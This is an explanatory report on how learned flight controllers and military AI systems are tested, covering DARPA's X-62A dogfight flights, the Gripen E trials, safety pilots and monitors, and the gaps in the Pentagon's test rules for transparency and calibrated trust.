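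DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used this approach to move learned dogfighting controllers from simulators to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified to imitate how other aircraft fly. In its first flights with the learned controllers, in December 2022, the X-62A fought simulated opponents. The test team reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

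By September 2023 the X-62A was flying close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and head-on passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights.

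According to DARPA, the programme made 21 test flights in this period and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This was a very fast pace for software that controls a fighter. It was possible because the safety pilots and the gradual increase in difficulty made a bad change unlikely to destroy the aircraft.

The same changes limit what the flights can show about reliability. Even if one unchanged program had completed all 21 flights without a failure, testers could only have ruled out a failure rate above about 13%, with 95% confidence, and they actually flew a series of different versions. DARPA also has not published who won the dogfights, so the tests are much better evidence for a way of testing learned controllers than for the skill of any particular controller.

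Nor did these flights show whether an ordinary pilot would rely on the software correctly. The programme studied pilots' trust mainly in other aircraft.

Testers have since extended the approach to other aircraft and tasks. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a learned program called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in three flights of simulated long-range combat, with a pilot on board who could take over. The opponent in the last flight was a real aircraft. The US Air Force also keeps a person in the cockpit in its 2026 tests of AI-capable F-16s.

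The CCA prototypes have no safety pilot. People on the ground can intervene only while the radio link works, and they may be slower to notice that an aircraft is flying abnormally. Automatic monitors therefore have to do more of the safety pilot's job. They can enforce limits such as a minimum altitude or distance, but an experienced pilot can also switch off a controller that is behaving oddly before it breaks a limit.

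### Which recommended properties do testers test?

The table compares four of the 2019 volume's aims with the public rules described above. A measure is something testers can assess, a threshold is a score the system must reach, and a required trial is one a programme cannot skip without an exception.

| Aim | Measure | Threshold | Required trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Partly: how well users can predict and interpret the system | None | Yes, as part of operational testing |
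| Calibrated trust | Partly: users' confidence and their reaction to surprises | None | Only a general evaluation of the team |
| Adaptive cognition | None | None | None |
| Interoperability | Yes: whether an interface follows its definition | Set by each interface | Checks of major interfaces, but no trial with a rival's part |

Individual programmes may set thresholds in their requirements, which are often secret. The Pentagon has good reasons not to set one figure for all of them, since a mistaken report from a weather drone matters less than one from an armed drone. But the general rules could require every programme to choose a figure and justify it, and the manual doesn't require this.

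Testers can assess transparency fairly well. If users can predict what a system will do, its displays and their training are probably working. A trial that compared crews with and without the system's explanations would also show whether the explanations are useful enough to justify their space on the screen.

To assess trust, testers following the manual evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This is the wrong measure if the aim is calibrated trust, because users can be too confident, as the Patriot crews of 2003 were. The separate requirement to test how users react to unexpected behaviour is much closer to what is needed, but it doesn't guarantee that a trial will include bad advice from the system.

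No rule requires testers to check whether a system can switch between ways of reasoning. The closest requirements are to test with unfamiliar data and to consider the combined results when a system uses several models. This is probably the right priority, because commanders care whether a drone copes with an unexpected situation and care little how many methods it uses to do so. Testers could measure this ability directly by giving the drone problems that its developers have never seen.

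Interoperability is the easiest of the four to test, because a message either follows the agreed format or does not. A trial in which one company's software replaces another's is stronger evidence that the parts are interchangeable. The Air Force ran such a trial with Hivemind and Lattice in February 2026, but the published rules do not require one before fielding.

A proper test of calibrated trust could be fairly small. If a programme wants its pilots to reject at least 90% of dangerous recommendations, testers could give 29 pilots one realistic bad recommendation each, hidden among good ones. If all 29 rejected it, the programme would have 95% confidence that it had met the target for that kind of mistake. If one pilot accepted it, the trial would need 46 pilots. Testers would also need to count the good recommendations that pilots rejected.
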